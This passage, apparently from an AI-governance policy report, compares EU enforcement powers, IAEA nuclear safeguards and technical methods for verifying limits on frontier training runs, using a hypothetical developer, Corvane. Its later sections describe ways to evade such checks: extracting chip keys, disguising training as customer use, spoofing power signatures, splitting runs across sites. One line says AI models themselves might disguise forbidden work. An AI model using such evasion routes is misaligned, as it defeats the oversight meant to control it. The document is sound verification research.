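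### What the Commission can demand from platforms

The best evidence that a supervisor can have direct powers over firms in many countries comes from EU law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets special rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the Commission designates such a service as very large, its provider must assess every year the risks that the service creates for society, such as the spread of illegal content. The provider must also reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit.

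Under Article 56, only the Commission may enforce these extra duties. The law's ordinary duties also apply to smaller services. For very large platforms, the Commission shares the power to enforce the ordinary duties with the country where the platform has its main European base. If the Commission opens a case, national regulators can no longer pursue the same suspected breach.

Articles 65 to 76 set out most of the Commission's tools. It can request information from a platform, its auditors and other businesses likely to have relevant information. A company may ignore a simple request, but risks a fine if it sends a misleading answer. It must answer a request made by formal decision. National regulators receive a copy after the request has gone out, whereas in chemical inspections the national government is notified before the company.

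The Commission can interview anyone who agrees to talk. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, seal rooms, and require staff to explain how algorithms work. Under Article 72 it can order a company to open its databases and keep documents that investigators might need. An AI inspectorate would need a similar power to make firms preserve computer records until its inspectors arrived.

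The Commission can fine a platform that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is 1% for offences such as giving misleading information or refusing an inspection. To make a company comply, the Commission can add a daily payment of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion for a breach, €200 million for a misleading answer and about €2.7 million for each day of delay.

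### What it can demand from AI developers

Article 88 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Commission does this through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. These powers are similar but not identical to the Commission's powers over online platforms.

| Power | Very large platforms (Digital Services Act) | General-purpose models (AI Act) |
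|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Article 67: from the provider and other businesses likely to know | Article 91: from the provider |
| Interview people | Article 68: if they consent | No equivalent |
| Enter premises | Article 69 | No equivalent |
| Examine the technology | Articles 69 and 72: algorithms and databases | Article 92: the model, including its source code |
| Order changes | Article 73 | Article 93: up to withdrawing the model from the EU market |
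| Fine | Article 74: up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Article 101: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fixed sum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Some contact begins with the company. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP in training must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Corvane's run would cross it in less than two and a half days. If Corvane decided on the run and started it on the same day, its notice could lawfully arrive more than eleven days after the crossing. Providers of the largest models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is close to what the October scientists want worldwide. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But the incident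 reports go to regulators, and the scientists want a registry that the public can eventually read.

A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the possible fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading. The AI Office can first ask less formally, through a "structured dialogue" with the company. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to an article by lawyers on the legal news site Mondaq.

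If documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It may do this to check whether the company is following the law or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026 describe what it can ask for. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include:

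- the model's weights and source code
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running
- every level of access that the company's own employees have.

The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a company could watch the tests, work out what the regulator was worried about, and fix only that.

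The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company can submit reasoned objections to an expert, but the Commission decides, so the company has less say over the choice of expert than a government has over chemical inspectors. In urgent cases, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

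The most striking gap in the Commission's powers is the lack of any right to enter a model developer's premises. It does have that right for some AI systems, the products built on top of models. Mondaq's lawyers explain that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises systems whose maker also made the underlying model, or systems built into very large platforms. So the Commission can demand a model's weights, but it can't enter the data centre that trained the model unless a product case gives it a reason. For an agreement on training runs, access to the data centre would matter more than access to the weights, since inspectors would mainly want to count chips and read the records of past jobs. Access to a finished model would not show whether the company had trained it before completing a required test.

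### Reports from employees

Employees can also report breaches directly to the Commission. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted online channel for people who work for or with providers of general-purpose models. They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language without giving their names, and can answer follow-up questions through the same channel. An international inspectorate could set up something similar as soon as it was established, because receiving reports requires no legal power.

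Protecting whistleblowers requires the involvement of national governments. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. A directive takes effect mostly through laws that each member state passes, so an engineer in Paris who lost her job after reporting would rely on French law and a French court. An engineer in San Francisco could send the same report, but the directive would probably not protect his job. This is a serious weakness, because most people with something to report about the largest models work outside the EU.

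### Why lawmakers put these powers in Brussels

EU law had usually left supervision to the country where a company had its European base. Many large technology companies chose Ireland, so people in Poland or Portugal depended heavily on Irish officials. Critics had complained for years that data protection law, which still works this way, was enforced slowly against the largest firms.

In the recitals to the Digital Services Act, which set out the reasons for the law, lawmakers also noted that very large platforms reach so many people that one breach can do harm in many countries, and that such breaches can be especially hard to identify. They therefore wanted the Commission to build up expertise that all member states could use. The recitals to the AI Act likewise justify central supervision of general-purpose models by the need to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Lawmakers also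 had a commercial reason for the Digital Services Act, which they based on Article 114 of the EU's main treaty. That article lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of its single market, which could easily fragment again if 27 regulators each interpreted the same platform's duties.

The lawmakers left national offices to supervise smaller platforms and most AI systems, and gave the Commission the cases that involved only a few companies with a very wide reach. The leading AI developers fit that description well.

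Centralising also makes it easier to pay for specialists. Very large platforms pay the Commission an annual supervision fee, which the law caps at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A similar fee could help an AI inspectorate compete with developers' salaries, but its budget would then depend on the profits of the firms it inspected.

### Where the Commission still needs national governments

The Commission has no police. When its officials inspect a platform, they may bring experts and staff from the national regulator, according to Prighter's *Chapter 4*, which reproduces that part of the Digital Services Act. They must tell the regulator before they arrive, and the Commission must consult it before making an inspection compulsory.

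If a company refuses an inspection, the state has to help the Commission's officials. The Digital Markets Act, a sister law about fair competition, has a very similar procedure. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 5* obliges the country concerned to assist the officials, with police where appropriate. In some countries the police need a judge's authorisation for this, so the officials have to wait for it. The judge can ask why the Commission suspects a breach, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Commission's file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Commission's decision was lawful (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter V*).

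Governments therefore give up their say over whether an inspection should happen, but keep control of the force that makes it possible. The same is true of the most drastic measure against a platform. If a very large platform goes on causing serious harm after the Commission has tried everything else, the Commission can ask the national regulator to seek a temporary restriction on access to the service, which only a national court can order.

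Member states are also involved earlier. Before it evaluates a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative. A committee of national officials had to give its opinion on the July rules. Neither body can stop the Commission from sending a particular question to a particular company.

The Commission's right of entry also ends at the EU's borders. The Commission can require an American or Chinese developer to provide remote access to a model, but its officials would need the consent of the company, and probably of its government, to enter a building in California or Beijing.

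### Is the EU too unusual to copy?

The obvious objection is that the EU has powers that ordinary international organisations lack. Its members have given it the power to make laws that bind companies without further national legislation. National courts must apply those laws even when they conflict with national law, and they help to collect the fines. European countries built this system over decades, alongside a common market. The United States and China share no such system, and Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes it very hard to imagine a treaty making American companies answer to a foreign regulator.

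The objection is right about the system as a whole, but an AI agreement wouldn't need all of it. Governments could write the inspectorate's rights into their own law once, as Corvane's home state did on the direct path, which is a much smaller commitment than joining the EU. A government could still repeal its law, but everyone would notice that much more easily than a government quietly dropping one awkward question.

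The International Seabed Authority, a UN-linked body with about 170 members, is also a precedent outside Europe. It regulates mining on the deep seabed beyond national waters. Private companies sign exploration contracts directly with the Authority, which can inspect their installations and penalise them for violations. Each company still needs a state to sponsor it, and the Authority controls the permission to mine that companies want. An AI inspectorate would have no such permission to give unless states first agreed that nobody could train a large model without its permission.

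The Commission's leverage over AI developers comes mainly from their access to EU customers, and it is considerable. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and their governments never agreed to let Brussels supervise them. They are subject to the AI Act because they offer their models in the EU, and most of those based elsewhere must appoint a representative there who can answer the Commission's requests. An international inspectorate would have no market of its own, but its member states could agree to close theirs to any company that refused to cooperate. This threat would have little effect on a developer that sells mainly at home, and none on one that keeps its best model for its own use or for its government.

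## The case for a mixture, as in nuclear safeguards

An inspectorate can check a government's reports without having any legal power over the firms. Under a mixed arrangement, each state stays responsible for its own companies and reports on them, while the inspectorate gathers enough evidence of its own to judge whether the reports are true. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked this way since the 1970s.

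A mixture might suit governments that would never let a foreign regulator fine their companies. They would keep their authority over the firms and remain answerable for them, but they would have to let outsiders check their statements.

The nuclear system uses two kinds of agreement. A comprehensive safeguards agreement obliges a state to account for its nuclear material and let the Agency check the accounts. The Additional Protocol, which states can accept or decline, helps the Agency look for material and activities that a government has not declared.

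### How the state and the Agency divide the work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards, which are checks on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in their peaceful nuclear activities, apart from material still in mines or ore processing. Their agreements follow the IAEA's model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153.

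The state has to run a national accounting system, which treats each plant, or each part of a large one, as a separate area. Staff measure what enters and leaves the area and regularly take stock of what is there. The plant keeps the records for at least five years, and the state sends the Agency reports drawn from them. It must report a change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. After each stocktake, it sends a balance:

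material unaccounted for = opening stock + material received or produced − material shipped or used − stock found at the next count

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 120 and ships 110. Its books show that it should hold 510 kilograms. If the stocktake finds 508, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The gap could come from theft, dust in the pipes or a badly calibrated scale. The Agency therefore has to report the limits of accuracy along with the amount missing. If the margin of error is 3 kilograms, a gap of 2 is little evidence of theft.

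All these figures come from the plant and the state, so the Agency makes its own checks. Its inspectors can:

- read the plant's records and compare them with the state's reports
- measure the material themselves
- watch the plant take samples, and obtain duplicates
- check the calibration of scales and other instruments
- use cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

A government that wanted to divert uranium would have to falsify its accounts so that they matched measurements it did not control.

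The number of inspections depends partly on how good the national system is. Under the model agreement, the Agency considers whether the state reports promptly, whether its figures agree with the Agency's own, and how far the plants' operators are independent of the state's accounting system. An AI agreement could similarly offer lighter inspection to states with competent and independent national authorities.

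In the European Union, a supranational body, the European Commission, carries out many of the tasks that the model agreement gives to the state. Nuclear plants report directly to the Commission under the treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The Commission has its own inspectors and can penalise operators. It passes the accounts to the IAEA, whose inspectors verify them alongside the Commission's, under an agreement between "the Community, the States and the Agency" (text from Law Insider). The European Commission (1979) recalled "lengthy and difficult discussions" with the IAEA over who would do what, and it wrote a separate text for Britain's agreement so as not to upset the compromises already reached. Still, Euratom shows that a regulator with direct powers over companies can coexist with an outside inspectorate that checks its work.

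### What the Agency needs a government to agree to

The IAEA's right to enter a nuclear plant comes from an agreement with the state, and the state keeps a good deal of influence over how inspectors use that right. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" sometimes miss this and describe the Agency as dealing with operators without the state's agreement.

The government approves the inspectors individually. The Agency's Director General sends it each candidate's name, qualifications and nationality, and the government has 30 days to reply. It can also withdraw its approval later. A government facing a chemical weapons inspection has less control over who comes, because it cannot remove anyone from the team once it has received notice of the visit. If a state keeps refusing inspectors, the Director General can refer the matter to the Agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states.

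Government officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the plant's staff, so they have to ask the operator to do what they need. On routine visits, they may go only to "strategic points" that the Agency and the state have agreed in advance. The Agency also needs prior agreement to install its own instruments or apply seals.

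The notice also goes to the government, and its length depends on the kind of visit:

| Kind of visit | Minimum notice to the state | What inspectors can see |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, at larger plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and sealed stores of such material | 24 hours | Agreed strategic points and records |
| Routine, elsewhere | One week | Agreed strategic points and records |
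| Unannounced routine | None | Agreed strategic points and records |
| Special | As promptly as possible after consultation | Extra places or information agreed with the state |
| Additional Protocol access | 24 hours in most cases | Declared sites and certain other places |
| Additional Protocol access during a visit to the same site | Two hours | Any place on the site |

Unannounced inspections are the closest the Agency comes to bypassing governments. It can make some routine inspections without warning, chosen by random sampling, but whenever practicable it must tell the state roughly when it expects to make them. Although the government can't prepare a particular plant for a particular day, it has still agreed to the system.

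The Agency can seek a special inspection when it considers the state's information and the results of routine visits inadequate. The two must consult at once, and any extra access requires the state's agreement. If they disagree, the Board can decide that action is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to take it without delay. The Board cannot make the state comply, and North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993. But if the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report this to all member states and the UN Security Council.

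The government's consent therefore matters most when it signs the agreement and settles the technical details. After that, inspectors don't need its approval for each routine visit.

### Looking for what a state has not declared

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Safeguards had not revealed the programme because they concentrated on material that states had reported. The IAEA Board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. According to an IAEA booklet, the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

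Besides its stocks of nuclear material, a state with a Protocol must declare fuel research that uses no nuclear material, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, factories making certain specialised equipment, and exports of that equipment. It must also provide its approved plans for nuclear fuel development over the next ten years (Congressional Research Service, 2017). A factory that makes parts for enrichment machines might hold no uranium, so the older accounts could miss it.

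Inspectors can then visit some of these places to resolve a question or check for undeclared activity. The notice rules appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The two-hour notice applies when inspectors are already making certain visits to a site and want to see another part of it, so there is little time to dismantle a hidden laboratory.

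The Protocol limits the Agency's access. The Agency can ask to visit a place with no declared nuclear connection, but its inspectors must start by taking environmental samples, such as dust that might contain traces of uranium. If the samples don't settle the question, they can look around the place, use radiation detectors, and take any other measures the state agrees to. If the state cannot provide access, it may offer a nearby location or some other way of answering the question. The Agency must normally give the government a chance to explain an inconsistency before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose.

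The Protocol also protects inspectors' freedom to contact headquarters and allows the Agency's instruments to send readings there without anyone present. Because these readings go directly from the Agency's own equipment to Vienna, a government can't secretly alter them. During the year to June 2025, the Agency approved the routine use of remote transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

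The Agency also supplements states' declarations and its own visits with satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and information from other governments. This practice does not depend on the Protocol, but the Protocol gives inspectors more ways to follow up what they learn. For each state, a team at headquarters evaluates all the relevant information. It works out how the state could obtain material for a weapon, estimates how long each route would take, and concentrates its effort on the quickest and most sensitive ones. By mid-2025 the Agency had prepared or updated plans for 45 states using the latest version of this method. In almost all of them, the expected number of field checks stayed the same or fell.

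An AI inspectorate could do the same kind of analysis. It would have to consider whether a country could build an undeclared data centre, rent chips abroad, split a large run between several sites, or disguise training as ordinary customer use. A country with one large data centre on a well-monitored electricity grid would probably need different checks from one with dozens of facilities.

### Who has accepted these rules

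Each state decides whether to conclude an Additional Protocol. Hiroshima for Peace quotes a draft from a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members that calls this a "sovereign decision" but describes the Protocol as a legal obligation once it is in force. According to the IAEA's 2025 report, 144 states had one in force on 30 June 2025, and another 47 had safeguards agreements without one. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), which lists the countries that have taken any step towards one, doesn't include Brazil, Argentina or Egypt.

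The current test is Saudi Arabia, which signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in July 2026 that does not include acceptance of the Protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said that other measures in preparation came close to the Protocol. Under the proposed deal, inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The deal would therefore provide the Protocol's short notice but not its wider access, which was the main reason for creating the Protocol.

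Another gap comes from an exemption for states with little or no nuclear material. The original version suspended both their duty to file an initial report and the IAEA's right to make checks. Thirteen states still had this version in mid-2025, and the IAEA can no longer draw any conclusion about them. A similar exemption in an AI agreement for countries with no large data centres could leave the same kind of gap. A developer could rent or build capacity in one of them, and the inspectorate would have no reports from before the developer arrived. These countries should at least have to declare that they have nothing to inspect.

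The most serious limit is that neither the United States nor China has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require one from the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. According to the Arms Control Association, all five have instead volunteered to let the Agency apply safeguards at selected facilities, and all five have Additional Protocols. Britain can remove a facility from its list at any time for national security reasons, under the text published by the UK government (2018).

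America's Protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance. It also took effect only in January 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it in June 1998. The US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) recommended sending it to the Senate almost four years after the signing.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, have mainly asked others to accept full nuclear safeguards. They could reasonably argue that checks designed to stop a country from building nuclear weapons make little sense for countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have them. That argument would not apply to an AI agreement that limited their own training runs. Without full access to American and Chinese data centres, inspectors could verify very little of such an agreement.

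### The six steps for an AI firm

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a version of this idea for AI. Companies would report to their governments before their largest training runs, declare large data centres and share safety test results. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems, and eventually try out its own audits and inspections. Only states whose systems it had certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield's scheme resembles the certification scheme that Trager and Harack had proposed, but gives an international body more scope to look inside data centres.

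Suppose that Corvane and its home state belonged to a mixed arrangement on the nuclear model.

Corvane would file its declaration with its national authority, which would send the inspectorate an entry for each site, not a national total. Corvane would have to keep the records behind each entry and let inspectors read them. Following the Additional Protocol, the declaration would also include data centres under construction and large chip orders.

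The nuclear timetable would be too slow for reporting a training run. If Corvane began its run on 1 March, it would pass the agreement's threshold of 10^26 FLOP on about 24 March. A state that followed the rule for changes in nuclear stocks could wait until 30 April to report it. Corvane should therefore send the same notification to the national authority and the inspectorate at the same time. The government could still correct the notification or stop the run, but it couldn't delay the inspectorate's copy.

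The inspectorate would notify the national authority of each inspection, and the authority would tell Corvane. A day's notice might be enough for most visits, with a random share unannounced. Two hours' notice would be practical only if inspectors were already at the site, so the inspectorate might post some permanently at the largest data centres. Corvane would have to preserve its computer records as soon as it received notice.

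**Entering and examining.** The home state would approve the inspectors in advance, preferably under the Protocol's rule that a government accepts a candidate unless it objects within three months. Its officials could attend the visit. The inspectorate would use its own electricity meter, put seals on equipment, and copy the records of past jobs itself. Unlike measurements of uranium, an engineer's answers may change when an official is in the room, so I would depart from nuclear practice here. Inspectors should be able to speak to staff alone.

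Corvane and its government would both comment on the draft findings before the inspectorate sent its conclusions to a governing board of member states. Nuclear safeguards keep more confidential, since the International Atomic Energy Agency gives its results to the state and shares specific details with its Board of Governors only as far as necessary.

**Sanctioning.** The board would ask the home state to act by a fixed date, and the home state would decide under its own law whether to fine Corvane or halt the run. If the home state wanted the run to continue, other states would have good evidence of that but no direct way to stop the company.

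The agreement would also need a rule for chips rented abroad. Under nuclear safeguards, a state must tell the Agency about larger exports of material, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares them for shipping, and the two countries must agree when responsibility passes from one to the other. An AI agreement could specify whether Corvane's home state or the country with the data centre would report a run. Belfield would have companies tell their government about large jobs that foreign customers run in their data centres, which would help match the two countries' records.

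### When the two accounts disagree

A mixture gives the inspectorate two accounts of the same activity, which will sometimes contradict each other. The firm might then receive conflicting questions or instructions. A government accused of hiding something could also blame the inspectorate's methods, and other states might struggle to tell whether the complaint was honest.

A state's account and an independent one can expose errors only if they can differ, so the arrangement is meant to allow some disagreement. Nuclear safeguards also have ways of handling it. The agreement sets out what each report must contain, the Agency can ask for clarification, and the state can take questions of interpretation to the Board. Some disputes can go to a tribunal of three arbitrators. A state cannot use arbitration to challenge or suspend the most serious conclusion, a Board finding that the Agency is unable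 to verify the state's accounts.

For AI, many contradictions would probably come from honest differences in how people define a training run. In the nuclear system, each state and the Agency settle such details in technical arrangements, which they should normally complete within 90 days of the state's safeguards agreement taking effect. An AI agreement would do better to set the same main definitions for all members, so that governments couldn't negotiate more lenient ones for their own companies.

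Other disagreements would be harder to resolve. If two figures for a drum of uranium differ, someone can weigh the drum again. Once a training run has finished, its chips are used for other work, so the inspectorate could only compare records from the time, unless it already had its own instruments in place.

### Weighing uranium and counting computation

Nuclear safeguards depend on measuring a physical substance in grams, and one objection to applying them to AI is that nobody can weigh a model's training. Belfield answers that the largest training runs also depend on physical things, namely huge, expensive data centres and a regular supply of specialised chips. He expected in 2024 that governance could focus on 5 to 10 companies. He also pointed out that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain involve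 only 1 to 3 companies each.

An inspectorate could also apply the accounting method to chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. Corvane's 50,000 chips provide 120 million chip-hours over 100 days. Suppose its records account for 114 million, including time when chips were idle or under repair. The missing 6 million could supply about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the agreement's threshold. A run above the threshold would need about 28 million chip-hours, so accounts accurate to within 5% could rule out an unrecorded run of that size at this site during those 100 days. But five such gaps, at different sites or in successive periods, would together provide enough chip-hours for one. Nuclear accountants face a similar problem if someone removes material a little at a time.

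Chip-hours don't show what the chips were doing, though. If Corvane labelled a training run as customer use, the accounts would include every hour and still balance. Inspectors would need to examine the job records closely or rely on monitoring built into the chips.

A bigger difference is that models can be copied. Removing plutonium from a store leaves less plutonium there, but copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so the accounts show no loss. The nuclear method could help enforce limits on training runs or the size of data centres, but it would be nearly useless for checking who has a copy of a dangerous model.

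A computation threshold can also become outdated, because better training methods may let a firm produce an equally capable model with less computation, whereas a kilogram of plutonium remains just as useful for a bomb. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if more computation stopped producing better models, if training methods became much more efficient, or if firms learned to spread training across many sites. An AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its threshold, and every revision would need the agreement of governments whose own companies it affected.

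## The case for monitoring technology that depends less on either route

A government that forwards a firm's records can do less harm if the inspectorate can detect any changes it makes to them. Some researchers therefore focus more on making evidence hard to alter on the way than on who delivers it. Nuclear inspectors partly achieve this with seals and cameras. AI researchers hope to go further and check what the chips computed.

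Monitoring technology that depends less on either route has supporters in both China and the United States. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that developers need not be the only ones holding records of what their models do, and that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. An article on Lawfare, an American website about law and national security, applies similar reasoning to a US-China treaty. Each government could run an agreed check on its own private data and show the other the result, with proof that it had run the right check on the right data. It is less clear whether such methods would work against a government determined to cheat.

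### Oversight, proofs and infrastructure

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November paper from the Safe AI Forum, discuss three complementary approaches. The labels are broad, but their plain meaning is roughly this:

- **Oversight-based verification** relies on people, such as auditors who read records, interview staff or watch a test.
- **Proof-based verification** relies on evidence that an outsider can check mathematically or by repeating a calculation.
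- **Infrastructure-based verification** relies on equipment in the place where the work happens, such as a meter on a data centre's power supply or a security feature inside a chip.

Human oversight depends most on the route, because someone has to admit the inspectors. Proofs depend on it least, since a forged proof fails the check no matter who delivers it. Monitoring infrastructure falls in between. Its readings can pass safely through a government, but someone has to install and repair the equipment.

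Shih and colleagues also look at how to turn a policy goal into a checkable claim. No instrument can confirm that a firm "trains responsibly", but instruments might confirm that Corvane started no run above 10^26 FLOP before completing a particular test.

### Records that a government can forward but not change

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists audit trails that are difficult to falsify among the tools for verification. A simple version at Corvane's data centre could work like this:

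1. Every hour, a device attached to the chips records which jobs ran and how many chips they used.
2. The device computes a fingerprint of the record, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the record.
3. Each new record includes the previous hour's fingerprint, so the entries form a chain.
4. The device signs each entry with a secret key stored inside it. The inspectorate holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one.
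5. The national authority forwards the signed entries, and the inspectorate checks the signatures and the chain.

If an official changes a figure, the signature no longer matches. If he deletes Tuesday's entries, Wednesday's entries no longer link to Monday's. He can still withhold all the data, but the inspectorate will notice within an hour or so. The agreement would have to state how long an interruption may last before it counts as a violation, because cables can break by accident.

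Corvane could even keep the full records and send inspectors only the fingerprints. Inspectors could later ask for the record of a particular hour and check whether it matched the fingerprint they already had. Corvane could not then alter the record without detection once it knew what they were looking for.

All of this protects a record only after the device has made it. If Corvane feeds the device false information, the inspectorate will receive an intact but false record. The secret key is another weak point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that would report their own location, and warns that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its position. Any signed record could be faked in the same way. The paper describes one remedy, an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

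*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more elaborate design, which is still schematic. A gateway device would capture the data going in and out of a group of chips and process it for later checking, without either side having to trust the other's processors. This would supply raw evidence of how the firm used its chips, but inspectors would need other methods to decide whether that use had broken a rule.

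### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can check a developer's training records by repeating parts of the training. Developers save snapshots of a model during training. Corvane would send the inspectorate fingerprints of these snapshots, and of the code and data it used between them. The inspectorate would choose some stretches of training at random only after receiving the fingerprints. Corvane would then deliver the starting snapshot, code and data for each chosen stretch to a small data centre that both sides trusted to keep them secret. Computers there would repeat the training and compare the result with the fingerprint of the next snapshot. The inspectorate would learn only whether the two matched.

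Sampling makes this affordable. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspectorate checks *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are false and the inspectorate checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 300. Corvane's 100-day run uses 120 million chip-hours. If each record covered 1,000 chip-hours, there would be 120,000 records, and a trusted facility with 1,000 similar chips could repeat 300 of them in about 12.5 days.

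Large violations are much easier to find than small ones. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take up about 23% of Corvane's chip-hours, so 12 random checks would have a 95% chance of hitting part of it. If Corvane spread the same run over ten data centres of that size, the false share would fall to 2.3%, and the inspectorate would need about 130 checks across all ten. When only one record in a thousand is false, 300 checks find a false one about 26% of the time.

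The formula assumes that every check on a false record exposes it. If checks work only half the time, the 95% in the first example falls to 78%. Some checks will probably fail. Chips working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and produces slightly different answers, so inspectors have to allow a margin that a cheat could exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists another unsolved problem, which is how to detect code and data that a firm has designed to pass the re-run while concealing something.

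Rerunning a firm's declared computations also can't reveal any it didn't declare. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine reruns with accounts such as a chip-hour balance, modeled on nuclear safeguards, and use sensors such as power meters to estimate the site's total computing independently.

### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think any one of these layers, if fully built, could be enough to verify compliance. The table combines their judgements with those of Scher and Thiergart.

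| Method | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately | Inspectors need physical access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Possible with little preparation | Results depend on how many people are in on the secret and how well they keep it |
| Limits on the data flowing between groups of chips | Probably possible with minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors need access to the hardware and must keep watching it |
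| Devices that read data passing between chips | Needs research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Sensors combined with repeated work | Needs research | Both sides must trust the data centre that repeats the work |
| Security features inside chips | Some already in commercial use, but not secure enough against a determined state | States may distrust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing |

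Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They call trusted computing facilities "a tall order", but estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant add-on for existing chips in less than two years. Baker and colleagues expect firms or states to be able to get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

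Work from 2026 has not closed the gap. Recent Nvidia chips have a protected mode that can prove which code ran without exposing the data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this works better for checking a single chip than a full training run, which uses thousands. Researchers are also trying to recognise training from electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current that an Nvidia chip drew during training, customer use and work unrelated to AI, including some training hidden inside declared customer use. An article from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, *AI needs trust*, cites early results suggesting that such patterns can help to tell training apart from other work, and calls for trials in working data centres.

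Those trials would matter because a government that knows which signals the sensors look for can try to fake them. Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work by its power use would probably be difficult if a state were trying to hide it, though easier if inspectors could see the code for a while. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that users, or AI models themselves, might also disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

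Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who count chips and install cameras do much the same job as chips that report their own location. They can also check the cables connecting the chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires very little. The inspectorate could let 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but restrict their connection to the rest of the site. This would make large training runs impractical without anyone needing to see the firm's code.

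Access is a poorer substitute for monitoring technology when inspectors need to know what a computer calculated. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group that published Harack and colleagues' report, points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Interviews and documents might help, but a dishonest firm controls much of what is in them.

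If neither access nor instruments can show whether a firm is complying, the inspectorate could ask it to switch the chips off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre and inspectors can easily confirm that it is off. Reliable instruments would let permitted work continue instead. Shutdown makes an agreement possible before those instruments are ready, but firms would bear the cost of idle chips until then, and governments would probably be less willing to sign.

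### Whether better detection exposes more

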